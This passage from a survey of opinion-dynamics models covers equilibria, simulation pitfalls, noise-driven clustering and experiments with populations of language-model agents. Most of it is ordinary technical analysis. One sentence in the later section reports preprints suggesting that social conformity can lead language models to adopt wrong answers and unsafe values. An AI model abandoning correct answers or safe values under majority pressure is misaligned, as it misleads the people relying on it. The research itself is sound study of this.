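| Triangle | 0, ±2.08, ±3.60 | 44.7%, 22.8%, 4.9% | 5,131 |
| Inverted semicircle | 0, ±1.89, ±3.42 | 64.6%, 15.7%, 2.0% | 12,806 |

The clusters were between 1.5 and 2.1 apart, although the theorem requires a distance of only 1. Large clusters formed quickly and small ones slowly, because people in sparse regions gain little by moving. In every run except the uniform one, a few people at the extremes had not joined a cluster when the simulation ended.

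The population as a whole became more moderate, but in the uniform run 35% of agents ended further from the centre than they began, because the crowd drew them outwards even though it was moving inwards.

These clusters need not be equilibria of a long game. When t is very large, the penalty for moving is almost zero, so everyone would go to the biggest cluster. Graber and colleagues conjecture that the equilibria are then clusters of equal size, far enough apart. In the finite bounded-confidence game, a member of one of two equal clusters gained by jumping to the other, because it then had one more neighbor. This gain disappears in a continuum, where a single agent adds nothing to a cluster's size.

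### When one agent still matters

Large finite games don't always resemble games with a continuum of agents. In *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics*, Iijima and Oyama consider N agents who leave the population at random times. A newcomer replaces each one and makes a choice that it keeps until it leaves.

In one example, newcomers choose whether to contribute to a public good. At each moment, everyone receives a payoff equal to the share of agents who contribute, and contributors pay a cost c. With a continuum of agents, nobody contributes, because no single agent affects the share.

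Suppose instead that newcomers see the population exactly and contribute only if everyone else does. If one newcomer doesn't contribute, no later one does either. The share of contributors then decays like e⁻ᵗ, and the free rider's average payoff is (1 + r)/(2 + r), where r is the discount rate. A contributor gets 1 − c. Contributing is better when c is less than 1/(2 + r), and universal contribution is then an equilibrium in every sufficiently large population.

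The other difficulty is that a game can have many equilibria. Suppose the payoff from option 1 is the share of people who choose it, and the payoff from option 0 is always c. If newcomers see the population exactly, they may all choose 1 only when the share at 1 has reached some threshold. With c = 0.6 and r = 0.1, any threshold from about 24% to 100% gives an equilibrium when the population is large. The population size needed for a good approximation could then depend on which equilibrium we consider.

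Iijima and Oyama solve both problems by letting newcomers see only a noisy signal of the population, and the signal's distribution changes smoothly with the population. One free rider among a million hardly changes what others see, so they cannot reliably punish it. They prove that the mean-field path approximates the finite population equally well for every strategy. In large populations, each agent's choice is almost optimal even if we falsely assume that the agent has no influence, so nobody contributes to the public good.

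Noise also selects an equilibrium in games with two options where people want to match one another. If agents are patient enough, only one equilibrium remains when the population grows first and the noise then shrinks. In this equilibrium, everyone chooses the option that would be best if all shares were equally likely. In the example above, the average share would be 1/2, so everyone chooses option 0 when c = 0.6. With exact observation, the continuum model has this equilibrium and many others.

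### Which majority wins

In the physicist Serge Galam's majority model, people repeatedly meet in random groups, and everyone in the minority adopts the majority's opinion. *N-player game formulation of the majority-vote model of opinion dynamics* (Soares and Fontanari, 2024) turns this into a game. An agent wins if its opinion has the majority in its group of N and loses otherwise. A losing agent then looks at a randomly chosen agent from another random group and copies that agent's opinion if that agent won.

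For an infinite population, the share x of people with opinion A follows the replicator equation,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(average payoff of A − average payoff of B)

Both unanimous states are stable fixed points. A third fixed point, x*, lies between them, where both opinions give the same payoff. It is also a Nash equilibrium, since nobody gains by switching, but it is unstable. Opinion A takes over the whole population if its initial share is above x* and disappears if it is below.

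If ties favour neither opinion, the threshold x* is 1/2. If ties always go to A and groups have four members, x* is about 0.35 in the game but 0.23 in Galam's original model. A population that starts with 30% for A therefore ends up unanimous for B in the game and unanimous for A in Galam's model. Both models reward majorities, and the outcomes differ only because people revise their opinions differently.

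In a finite population, chance can affect which opinion wins when the starting share is near x*. In simulations with groups of four and a starting share of 52%, runs with 10,000 agents deviated visibly from the replicator equation, while runs with 100,000 followed it closely. With M agents, the range of starting shares from which either opinion could win was proportional to 1/√M.

An infinite population that starts at exactly 1/2 stays evenly split forever. In a finite population, chance creates a slight majority, and imitation enlarges it until all agents agree. Soares and Fontanari's fitted formula gives an average time to unanimity of about 16 rounds for 3,200 agents, with each agent getting on average one chance to revise per round. This time grows only logarithmically with population size, so even a very large population does not stay split for long.

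The two models differ most when some people never change their minds. In Galam's model their share is constant. In the game they always count as winners, and others copy their inflexibility along with their opinion. If all of them hold A, opinion B dies out. If both sides have inflexible members, only inflexible people remain, and the population stays polarised. This result depends on the assumption that people can copy inflexibility. If they copied only opinions, the share of inflexible people would stay constant, as in Galam's model.

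## What agent-based simulation can show about equilibria

Many opinion models are too complicated for the theorems in the earlier sections, so researchers run them on a computer and look at where the opinions end up. A simulation study usually has these steps:

1. Choose the initial opinions, either a fixed profile, such as opinions evenly spaced from 0 to 1, or random draws.
2. Choose the update order: everyone together, or one agent or pair at a time.
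3. Apply the update rule until a stopping rule ends the run.
4. Test whether the final profile is a fixed point and, if the agents have payoffs, an equilibrium.
5. Repeat with new initial opinions or a new random order.
6. Change a parameter, such as the confidence bound, and repeat everything. This is a parameter sweep.

Each kind of result is evidence for something different:

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
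|---|---|---|
| The update rule leaves the final profile unchanged | This profile is a fixed point | Whether other runs reach one |
| No agent can gain more than a small amount at the final profile | The profile is an approximate equilibrium | Whether an exact equilibrium is nearby |
| A run without randomness returns exactly to an earlier profile | This run repeats forever | How many other runs do so |
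| Many random runs end in different ways | Roughly how often each outcome occurs | Outcomes too rare to appear |

If 15 of 30 runs end in consensus, the true share could easily be anywhere from 32% to 68%. If 500 of 1,000 do, the range narrows to between 47% and 53%. No number of runs can prove that every run converges, because there are infinitely many initial profiles, but a single run that cycles disproves it.

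### When to stop a run

The simplest stopping rule ends a run when no agent moves more than a small distance in a round. This rule can stop a run long before the opinions settle. In the earlier example with 500 agents at 0.1, 500 at 1.9 and one at 1, no agent moves more than 0.0018 in the first round. A program that stops when all moves are below 0.002 would report three clusters, although the group would reach consensus almost 300 rounds later.

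For the Hegselmann–Krause rule with equal confidence bounds, the proof that every run terminates also gives a safe stopping threshold. If every agent moves less than ε/n² in a round, where ε is the confidence bound and n is the number of agents, the next profile is a fixed point. In this example, the threshold is about one millionth.

Di Mare and Latora show that a fixed stopping time can matter a lot. In their pairwise game, a player that keeps its opinion instead of compromising gains b + c but forgoes a bonus of 1/d, where b is the payoff for standing firm, c is the payoff for drawing the other player to an intermediate opinion, and d is the distance between the two opinions. Both players therefore compromise when d is at most 1/(b + c), which reproduces the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule with that confidence bound. Without the bonus, all players keep their opinions forever.

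They then gave 500 agents random levels of stubbornness and persuasiveness and counted the large clusters after 500,000 meetings, averaging over 30 runs. The number of clusters rose with the payoff for standing firm. But in longer runs, one large cluster formed whatever that payoff was. In one run with a high payoff, it held about 96% of the agents after more than five million meetings. The count at 500,000 meetings therefore measured how quickly opinions merge and was a poor guide to how many clusters remain in the end.

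### Testing a profile for equilibrium

An agent's regret is the most it could gain by changing its opinion while all the others keep theirs. To test a profile of opinions, a program computes every agent's regret and takes the largest. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if the largest regret is zero, and an approximate equilibrium if it is small.

In the quadratic opinion game, agent i's cost is a parabola, and its regret is

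(1 + dᵢ) × (distance from its best response)²

where dᵢ is the total weight it gives to others. Low regret does not guarantee that the equilibrium is close. Suppose 100 agents are all neighbours with weights of 1, everyone has the intrinsic opinion 0, and everyone currently expresses 0.1. Each agent's best response is 0.099, so its regret is 100 × 0.001² = 0.0001. The only equilibrium is for everyone to express 0, a tenth of the scale away. In this game, if the largest distance from a best response is δ, the equilibrium is at most (1 + D)δ away, where D is the largest total weight. Here that bound is exactly 0.1.

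When an agent's payoff can have several local maxima, a program that checks for equilibria must search the whole opinion scale for a better opinion. Under the road-building payoffs for the Hegselmann–Krause model, an agent's best opinion is the average of the other agents' opinions within ε of it, since otherwise moving to that average would raise its payoff. Those opinions are consecutive when sorted, so the program only has to try the average of each consecutive group, and with n agents there are at most n(n − 1)/2 such groups. A program that tries only small moves would wrongly accept many profiles with several clusters as equilibria.

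The test applies to one-shot games. If agents can punish a deviation in later rounds, as in an infinitely repeated game, the program has to compare the whole future with and without the deviation, so it needs the agents' strategies as well as their current opinions.

### A conjecture that 2,000 runs supported

The refuted conjecture that opinions always converge under unequal confidence bounds is a good test of what random runs can show. Mirtabatabaei and Bullo ran 100 simulations for each of ten group sizes, in both the bounded-confidence and the bounded-influence model. At each step they calculated where the opinions would go if the pattern of who hears whom never changed again. They counted a run as convergent only when the opinions were so close to that limit that, by their theorem, the pattern could no longer change.

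All 2,000 runs passed, so each of them converges. The 1,000 bounded-confidence runs also show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of groups drawn this way fail to converge, averaged over the ten sizes. They give no such support to the claim that every run converges. In explaining why their test always succeeded, Mirtabatabaei and Bullo assumed that a limit exists, which was the conjecture itself.

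The six-agent cycle of Etesami and Touri has some bounds above the simulated range, but halving all its opinions and bounds brings it within range without affecting the cycle. Random draws were still very unlikely to find it. If the two end agents are a distance of 1 apart, the cycle needs

- bounds below about 0.0043 for the two end agents
- bounds between about 0.248 and 0.261 for the two outer agents
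- bounds between about 0.583 and 0.591 for the two inner agents

At half size, these ranges are half as wide. If six bounds are drawn at random between 0 and 0.3, the probability that they fall within these ranges, with the agents in any roles, is less than one in a billion, and the opinions must also be suitable. Other cycles may be easier to find, but a few thousand random runs would reveal only those that occur fairly often.

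A directed search can find rare cycles. If one fixes in advance who hears whom in each round, each round is a linear calculation, so it is easy to solve for a profile that returns to itself and then check that it produces the assumed pattern. Searches can also fail. *Non-convergence in heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause dynamics* reports an unsuccessful search for a bounded-influence cycle with few agents.

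Ordinary computer arithmetic can represent only finitely many numbers, so every run without randomness eventually repeats a profile. Such a simulation therefore cannot settle the open question of whether opinions can change forever without repeating.

### Rounding errors

Most programs use floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers in binary with about 16 significant decimal digits and cannot represent 0.2, 0.6 or 0.8 exactly. In the standard format, 0.8 − 0.6 comes out as 0.20000000000000007, which is more than the stored value of 0.2. Two agents at 0.6 and 0.8 with a bound of 0.2 should meet at 0.7, but in the simulation they never influence each other.

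The error can affect a whole group. Suppose six agents start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, again with a bound of 0.2. In exact arithmetic, the Hegselmann–Krause rule keeps the profile symmetric, and the agents end in two clusters of three, at about 0.33 and 0.67. In floating-point arithmetic, every neighbouring pair is within the bound except the pair at 0.6 and 0.8. After one round the top two agents are both at 0.9 and the next is at 0.5, so the top two remain a separate cluster.

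Izquierdo and Polhill (2006), in *Is Your Model Susceptible to Floating-Point Errors?*, warn that very small errors can greatly affect a model's outcome. Comparisons are a typical weak point, because a tiny error can change which branch the program takes. Polhill, Izquierdo and Gotts describe a published model of land use in which such comparisons created "ghost" agents, which some parts of the program could detect and others could not.

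Adding a small tolerance to the bound fixes the examples above, but it causes errors in other profiles by putting some agents in contact who should be slightly out of reach. The alternative is to store every opinion as an exact fraction, which is slower because the numerators and denominators can grow with every round.

### Critical values of the confidence bound

A parameter sweep tests only some values, and the outcome can change between them. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, studied their model partly by simulation. In *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) wrote that their analysis had wrongly suggested smooth transitions as the confidence bound increases. The transitions are irregular, and a group that reaches consensus at one bound can end up split if everyone is more open-minded.

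Raising the confidence bound can break a consensus, even with eight agents. Suppose five start at 0 and the others at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.95. With a bound of 0.48, the agent at 0.5 is out of range of the five at 0. It moves up to 0.57, stays within range of agents on both sides, and after four rounds all eight agree on about 0.18. With a bound of 0.5, it is in range of all five and drops to about 0.21, while the highest agent moves to 0.725. These two are now out of range of each other, and the run ends with seven agents at 0.12 and one at 0.725. The group reaches consensus again at bounds of 0.5125 and above. A sweep that tried only 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 would find two clusters at the first two values and consensus at the third, and would miss the consensus just below 0.5.

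Hegselmann's solution is to find every value of the bound at which the run changes. For equal bounds the procedure is:

1. Take the smallest distance between two different initial opinions. This is the first critical value.
2. Run the model with that bound until it stops.
3. Find the smallest distance that ever occurred in the run between two agents who could not hear each other. This is the next critical value.
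4. Repeat from step 2 until everyone hears everyone from the start.

Any bound between two neighbouring critical values gives exactly the same run as the lower one. For the profile (0, 0.2, 0.4, 1) the critical values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the following table covers every possible bound:

| Bound | Final opinions |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 1 |
| From 0.2 to below 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1 |
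| From 0.4 to below 0.6 | The same, one round sooner |
| From 0.6 to below 0.8 | Consensus at 0.375 |
| From 0.8 to below 1 | Consensus at about 0.383 |
| 1 or more | Consensus at 0.4 |

The procedure depends on comparing distances that are exactly equal, so Hegselmann concludes that it requires exact fractions.

Molignini (2025), in *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, set out to prove three conjectures from Hegselmann's article. The first is that the number of critical values is always finite. The second is that runs for two neighbouring critical values are identical up to the round in which the distance that determines the higher value first occurs. The third is that shifting or stretching all the opinions changes nothing essential if the bound is stretched by the same factor.

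The second and third proofs are sound, but the first has a gap. It relies on the claim that a rising sequence with an upper limit must end, and the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … is a counterexample. The result is still true. If n agents have the same bound, they stop changing their opinions within n⁶/4 + 1 rounds, whatever the bound is. Each round has only finitely many possible patterns of who hears whom, and these patterns and the initial opinions determine all later opinions. So only finitely many distances can occur, and every critical value is one of them.

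### Update order and population size

With a bound of 0.5, the eight agents above split if they all update together. If they update one at a time, the result depends on the order. If the highest agent updates twice before anyone else, it moves from 0.95 to 0.725 and then to about 0.49. All the opinions are then within 0.5 of each other, and the group reaches consensus. If the agent at 0.5 goes first, it drops to about 0.21, and the highest agent stays at 0.95 forever. When the order is random, researchers therefore have to repeat runs even from the same initial opinions.

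The number of agents can also change the outcome. *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics* (Lorenz, 2006) gives an example with evenly spaced opinions and a bound of 0.17 times their range, in which adding agents turns a split into consensus. In the larger group, three big blocks form within eight rounds, with two small groups between them. The small groups then pull the blocks together, but so slowly that the profile at first looks final.

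To remove the effect of population size, Lorenz divided the scale into classes and followed the share of the population in each. This version also comes to a near-standstill and then slowly reaches consensus. Lorenz acknowledged that floating-point errors could affect the calculations but expected them to make little difference to the overall picture. That may be right for the broad pattern, but Hegselmann later showed that computing the exact transitions requires exact arithmetic.

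### Random shocks and stable distributions

In many simulations the next profile depends partly on chance, because agents meet at random or their opinions receive random shocks. If the probabilities for the next profile depend only on the current one, the process is a Markov chain. It may have no fixed point that the agents can reach, but it can still have a stable distribution, whose probabilities for each profile stay the same after another update.

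Suppose two extremists hold fixed opinions of 0 and 1, and a third agent listens to both. If the third agent averages all three opinions in every round, its opinion converges to 1/2. If it meets one randomly chosen extremist at a time and moves halfway towards that extremist, its opinion never settles. The stationary distribution is uniform, because an opinion that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 moves to a random point in the lower or upper half of that range with equal probability. Mathias, Huet and Deffuant, in *Bounded confidence model with fixed uncertainties and extremists*, report that opinions can fluctuate indefinitely in this way.

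Several models have only one stable distribution. *Uniform-in-Time Boltzmann Mean-Field Limits for Anchored Binary Opinion Dynamics* (2026) proves this for a model in which agents with fixed anchors meet in pairs. The proof covers any finite number of agents and shows that the opinion distribution converges to the stable one exponentially fast. In such a model, a long enough run gives the same statistics from any reasonable starting point.

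Shocks also spread out the opinions within a cluster, so a test that counts only identical opinions as a cluster would find none. *A Utility-Driven Bounded-Confidence Model for Opinion Dynamics* (2026) calculates that these opinions approximately follow a bell curve with variance Δ²/(2μ(1 − μ)), where Δ is the size of the shocks and μ is the mixing parameter.

### Noise in the Hegselmann–Krause model

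Pineda, Toral and Hernández-García (2013), in *The noisy Hegselmann-Krause model for opinion dynamics*, let one random agent act at a time. With probability m the agent jumps to a random opinion, and otherwise it follows the usual averaging rule. If m is small, noisy clusters form. If m is above about 0.51, opinions stay spread out, whatever the confidence bound. To find this threshold, they added a small ripple to an even spread of opinions. Averaging makes the ripple grow at a rate of at most about 1.06(1 − m), and random jumps flatten it at rate m, so it cannot grow when m is above 1.06/2.06 ≈ 0.51.

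Near a transition between outcomes, chance can move a finite population from one outcome to the other. In simulations with 1,000 agents and m = 0.02, a bound of 0.27 gave one large cluster and a bound of 0.23 gave two. At 0.242 the population kept switching between one and two, so the last profile of one run could show either. With jumps of limited length, Pineda and colleagues saw one switch from a single large cluster to two but never saw a switch back, even in very long runs. A switch back may be impossible or only rare.

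Wang and colleagues, whose ripple calculation for the noise-free model appeared in the section on equal bounds, applied small continuous shocks of size σ to opinions on a scale wrapped into a circle of length 1. They found a phase transition, an abrupt change from clusters to disorder as the noise grows, but only for small confidence bounds R. For larger bounds the change is gradual. An even spread is unstable, and breaks up into clusters, when

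σ² < (4/3)R³

For R = 0.1, a spread-out population becomes stable at a noise level of about σ = 0.04, but clusters become unstable only at about σ = 0.26. Between these levels, the outcome can depend on whether the agents start together or spread out, so a simulation should try both.

Several clusters may not last even when noise is low. The centre of a cluster of n agents drifts at random and takes about d²n/σ² time units to move a distance d. For σ = 0.05 and d = 0.2, that is about 800 units for 50 agents and 80,000 for 5,000. Clusters drifting on a line eventually meet and merge. A run of 10,000 units would therefore probably end with one cluster in the small population and several in the large one, although both populations follow the same rule.

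### Noise that keeps clusters apart

Mergers like these make lasting diversity hard to explain. Mäs, Flache and Helbing (2010), in *Individualization as Driving Force of Clustering Phenomena in Humans*, point out that existing models with continuous opinions predict long-run uniformity unless some groups are perfectly separated from others. In their own model, everyone influences everyone, though similar people influence each other more. An agent's opinion receives larger shocks when many others share it, which represents a wish to be different.

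If everyone receives shocks of the same size, opinions tend to become uniform or scatter without forming clusters. If the shocks are larger where opinions are more crowded, several clusters can coexist for a long time. A cluster that grows too large loses members, who can join other clusters or form new ones. Because individual clusters appear and disappear, the diversity is a property of the stable distribution.

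Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz (2016), in *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, found that noise plays a similar role in bounded-confidence models. If agents listen even rarely to someone outside their bound, clusters normally merge into consensus. If agents also sometimes adopt a completely random opinion, clusters persist. Small local shocks let clusters drift together, whereas jumps across the whole scale keep supplying agents who can form new clusters.

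### Comparing models with data

The simulations by Lorenz, Pineda and colleagues, Di Mare and Latora, and Mirtabatabaei and Bullo all start from artificial opinions, either evenly spaced or random. They show what follows from a rule, but not whether people follow it. Earlier sections include direct evidence on that question, such as the measured adoption thresholds and the experiment in Indian villages that favoured averaging over Bayesian reasoning.

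Researchers can also fit a model to surveys, but a single survey contains little information about the update rule. If many people each listen to the two extremists at 0 and 1, as in the example above, their opinions are spread evenly over the scale at any moment. In one survey, researchers cannot distinguish them from a population that starts evenly spread and never changes its mind. Asking the same people a second time is enough to tell the two populations apart.

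Data on individual changes are therefore especially valuable. *Calibrating an Opinion Dynamics Model to Empirical Opinion Distributions and Transitions*, by Martin Gestefeld and Jan Lorenz, fits a model to both individual changes and the overall distribution of opinions. Even a good fit to both would not show that the opinions are in equilibrium, because a slowly changing population can look stable between two surveys.

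Molignini's third result implies that a survey's range, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 10, makes no difference, provided the confidence bound changes in proportion. But if respondents see a bigger step between 5 and 6 than between 8 and 9, distances on the survey scale do not match those the model assumes. An agent that seems to be within someone's bound may then be outside it, which can change the predicted number of clusters.

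## Simulated populations of language models

In some recent simulations, a language model generates each agent's opinion. The program sends the model a prompt containing other agents' messages or opinions, often with a short description of the agent's personality, and records the answer as the agent's new opinion. These simulations have no explicit update rule, and the model's answers are partly random, so the same prompt can produce different opinions.

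In a population of language models, a profile of opinions is a fixed point if every agent, shown what it would see in that profile, repeats its opinion with probability one. Researchers can only estimate this probability, by sending the same prompt many times. If an agent gives the same answer 200 times out of 200, its chance of switching could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If all the agents in a group of 1,000 switched at that rate, an average of 15 would switch in each round.

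### Agreement on a meaningless choice

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) tests whether agents will agree on something arbitrary. Half the agents start with one meaningless label, such as k, and half with another, such as z. At each step the program picks a random agent, shows it a list of all the others with their current labels, and asks which label it wants to support. The prompt calls the others "friends", leaves out the agent's own current label, and doesn't mention agreement or offer a reward. A round has as many steps as there are agents.

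In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs of ten rounds, while agents running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

De Marzo and colleagues then measured how often an agent picks a label as its popularity changes. Score the two labels +1 and −1, and let m be the group's average. For every one of the ten models except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability of choosing +1 is close to

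(1 + tanh(βm))/2

where β is the model's "majority force". At β = 0 agents choose at random, and as β grows they follow the majority more reliably. This is the logit rule from the section on existence theorems, for agents who benefit from agreeing with one another.

In a very large group, m stops changing when m = tanh(βm). If β is at most 1, the only solution is m = 0, an even split. If β is 2, the even split is unstable, and in each of the two stable solutions about 98% of agents share the same label. A finite group fluctuates around one of these stable solutions and may reach unanimity by chance.

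According to the formula, an agent that sees a unanimous group still dissents with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)). In a group of N agents, that makes about N/(1 + e^(2β)) dissenters per round, which is below one if β is greater than about half the natural logarithm of N. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the fluctuations. Above it, groups agree quickly. Below it, the time to agreement grows exponentially with the number of agents. For most models β falls as the group grows, while the threshold rises, so each of these models has a largest group that can agree in practice:

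| Model | Largest group that can agree | Majority force needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest size tested | not reached |

The evidence at the largest population sizes is limited, because the average agreement time for GPT-4 Turbo comes from three runs at 500 agents and only one at 1,000. The newest model in the study dates from June 2024, so the study did not measure the limits of late-2026 models.

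These runs stop when the group is unanimous, so they show that agents reach agreement but not that they keep agreeing. If the formula is exactly right, unanimity is not a fixed point, and above the threshold the group has a stable distribution concentrated on the two unanimous profiles and those close to them. If instead the true chance of dissenting from a unanimous group is zero, each unanimous profile is a fixed point. Fitting a smooth curve to the choices cannot distinguish these cases.

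Because nobody gave the agents payoffs, we also can't say whether unanimity is a Nash equilibrium. If we assigned each agent a payoff equal to the share of others who hold its label, the two unanimous profiles would be the only pure equilibria. But we would be inferring these payoffs from the agents' choices, so they could not explain those choices.

Agents conform less reliably when the options have meaningful labels. When the labels were "yes" and "no", the models were so biased towards "yes" that agents no longer reliably joined even a unanimous majority. De Marzo and colleagues therefore gave the options meaningless labels and randomly swapped them.

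*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up preprints suggesting that conformity can also lead models to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values.

### Friends, enemies and social pressure

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated more than 10,000 communities whose agents exchange written messages. Most had 32 agents, each linked to some of the others by friendly or unfriendly ties. The agents discussed either a competition mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement to accept or reject. For the mathematics problems, each agent saw the worked solution to a different problem, which gave it some expertise of its own. For the political statements, each agent received a profile based on a real person.

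In each of eight rounds, every agent read its neighbours' latest messages, grouped by whether it tended to agree or disagree with the sender. It then answered immediately, without reasoning, and wrote a two-sentence message. To reduce noise, the researchers sampled each answer five times and used the average, on a scale from −1 to +1, as the agent's opinion.

The main experiment used the small models GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. El and colleagues selected the questions on which the agents' initial answers varied most, because interaction has little effect when a model always gives the same answer. The results therefore describe questions on which the models were unsure.

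El and colleagues sort communities into three regimes: consensus, where most agents hold strong opinions on the same side; polarisation, where most hold strong opinions on opposite sides; and indifference, where most hold weak opinions. Communities tended to start indifferent and grow more convinced, and the share in consensus rose every round.

The researchers chose the boundaries between these regimes separately for each model and type of question so that each regime would contain a third of the observations. For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, a community counts as indifferent even if 29 of its 32 agents gave the same answer five times out of five and the other three did so four times out of five. The regimes are useful for following one model over time but do not measure how common indifference or polarisation is.

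To explain the changes, El and colleagues fitted a rule in which agents favour opinions that put them under less social pressure. If sⱼ is the opinion of agent j, +1 or −1, agent i next chooses +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−hᵢ)), where

hᵢ = gᵢ + a × (sum of friendly neighbours' opinions) + b × (sum of unfriendly neighbours' opinions)

and gᵢ is the agent's own leaning on the question. The fitted a is between 0.99 and 3.03, and b is between −0.47 and 0.73. In most settings b is positive, so agents moved towards even the neighbours they were supposed to disagree with, though less strongly. El and colleagues conclude that unfriendly ties are too weak to hold two camps apart.

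The fitted model has a potential function. Every tie in the experiments runs both ways with the same sign, and the rule uses the same a and b for every agent. An exact potential is therefore

Φ = −(g₁s₁ + … + gₙsₙ) − a × (sum of sᵢsⱼ over friendly pairs) − b × (sum of sᵢsⱼ over unfriendly pairs)

When one agent switches, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's social pressure, −sᵢhᵢ. The symmetry comes from the experiment's design and the fitted formula, so it isn't evidence that language models influence one another equally.

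If we model each agent as minimizing the social pressure on it, the opinion profile with the lowest potential is a Nash equilibrium of the fitted game. At such an equilibrium, each agent is at least as likely to keep its opinion as to switch. Agents answer randomly, so they can still leave the equilibrium. In the main experiment they also update simultaneously, so the potential may not fall, and two friends with opposite opinions may keep swapping opinions.

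The mathematics communities became more accurate on average, and wrong majorities switched to the correct answer more often than the reverse. El and colleagues attribute this to a stronger pull from neighbours who currently hold the correct answer. For GPT-4o-mini, the fitted pull of a friendly neighbour is 3.22 if the neighbour is right and 2.91 if it is wrong. But the same formula describes friendly neighbours who all pull towards their own answers with equal strength, 3.065, and each add a push of 0.155 towards the correct answer, whether they are right or wrong. We therefore cannot tell from the fit whether correct agents are more persuasive or whether any discussion helps an agent find the answer.

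On political statements, communities running on three of the four models drifted to the right. The share of communities with a right-leaning majority rose from 75% to 96% for Gemma, from 52% to 67% for Qwen and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o-mini. For Llama, it stayed near 53%.

El and colleagues observed the agents for only eight rounds, and four runs of the same community often ended in different categories. Most agents never changed sides, but the next largest group switched more than twice. These results don't suggest that a whole profile stops changing. When El and colleagues ran the fitted rule for 500 rounds, it predicted a stable distribution concentrated on strong opinions. It is unknown whether the agents would follow that prediction over 500 rounds.

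### Does the rule hold for newer models?

El and colleagues tested their fitted rule on new questions by predicting each agent's next opinion. A rule that always predicts no change would score 50% on their measure. The fitted rule scored 75–86% for the next round, and 61–77% when predicting the whole run from the opening opinions.

They also ran 64 agents on one network, half using GPT-5.6 Sol and half using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both models are much newer than GPT-4o-mini, although OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and had released more capable models by the end of that year. The fitted rule again predicted the next round best, scoring about 80% on mathematics and 82% on politics. For whole runs on mathematics problems, however, it scored 67%, and a simpler rule that ignores the network and uses only the average opinion scored 71%. With only one network and one run per question, the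 test is weak evidence that the network matters in the same way for newer models.

The advantage also shrinks when agents update at random times. With GPT-4o-mini, a version of the rule adapted to this setting correctly predicted 80.4% of opinions on political statements, compared with 78.3% for a rule that assumes opinions never change.

Binary opinions are another limitation. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that they cannot represent agents who agree on some issues and disagree on others. In its model, each agent also keeps updating how close it feels to the others.

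### Two political camps

*Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) simulates agents that choose whom to talk to. Each run has 1,000 agents with opinions on a five-point scale from left to right, and 40% of them start out neutral. In each round, an agent gives reasons for its opinion and decides whether to talk to its current partner or a random new one. It then writes a message to persuade that partner, and revises its opinion after reading the messages it has received.

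The main runs use GPT-3.5, which was several generations old when the paper appeared. The share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on support for the two main US parties, to 0.4% on gun control and to 5.1% on an abortion ban. Most of the other agents formed a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp. Runs with GPT-4o, ChatGLM, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3 gave similar results, though these models also predate those of late 2026.

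The left-leaning camp was larger at first. To find out why, Piao and colleagues paired agents who agreed and let one try to persuade the other. Right-leaning agents sometimes switched to the left, but none switched the other way. Agreement on a right-leaning opinion was therefore not a fixed point. Even rare switches can cause a slow drift if nothing reverses them. If 1% of the right-leaning agents switched in each round and none came back, half of that camp would be gone after 69 rounds.

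Piao and colleagues traced the switches to agents whose messages or opinions didn't match the views they were supposed to hold. They made agents check their own text and rewrite it until it was consistent. The two camps became balanced, and they concluded that the polarisation comes from interaction rather than the model's political bias. But the check also changes the update rule by making agents more likely to stick to their current opinion.

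Polarisation seems to require letting agents choose their partners. When Piao and colleagues replaced the self-chosen links with a random or static network, one camp came to dominate. That fits the results in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026), which tested five models on fixed networks. When a strongly opinionated agent faced a hostile neighbour, it moved towards the neighbour's opinion or kept its own. In a network with two opposing communities, the opinion gap shrank to 38–55% of its initial size. The gap stayed almost unchanged only when the prompts told agents to favour evidence for their existing views.

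The two studies differ on whether meeting an opponent makes an agent more extreme. Piao and colleagues found some cases in which it did, but several of their comparisons are based on only 22 to 65 interactions.

Piao and colleagues also tested five ways to reduce polarisation, using rounds 35 to 40 of the run on party support. They measured polarisation as the average distance from neutral on a scale from 0 to 2, which was about 1.3 without intervention.

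| Intervention | Reduction in average distance from neutral |
|---|---|
| Prompt agents to be open to other opinions | 0.152 |
| Add influencers who send neutral messages | 0.114 |
| Make agents interact at random | 0.037 |
| Show agents only moderate messages from the other side | 0.019 |
| Prompt agents to seek out people with different views | 0.006 |

The first result is partly due to the prompt, which tells agents to be open-minded. The statistical tests also treat six successive rounds as six independent observations. They therefore show that polarisation fell during these rounds, but provide little evidence about whether a new run would give the same result.

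Piao and colleagues describe the profile at round 35 as converged, meaning only that the opinion distribution had nearly stopped changing. Individual agents could still have been switching sides in equal numbers, or the distribution could have been drifting slowly. Repeating each agent's prompt many times at round 35 would help distinguish these possibilities. Agents were told to persuade others but received no payoff, so Nash equilibrium isn't defined here either. The links can also run one way, so the social-pressure model's potential function would not generally exist.

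### Do language models average their opinions?

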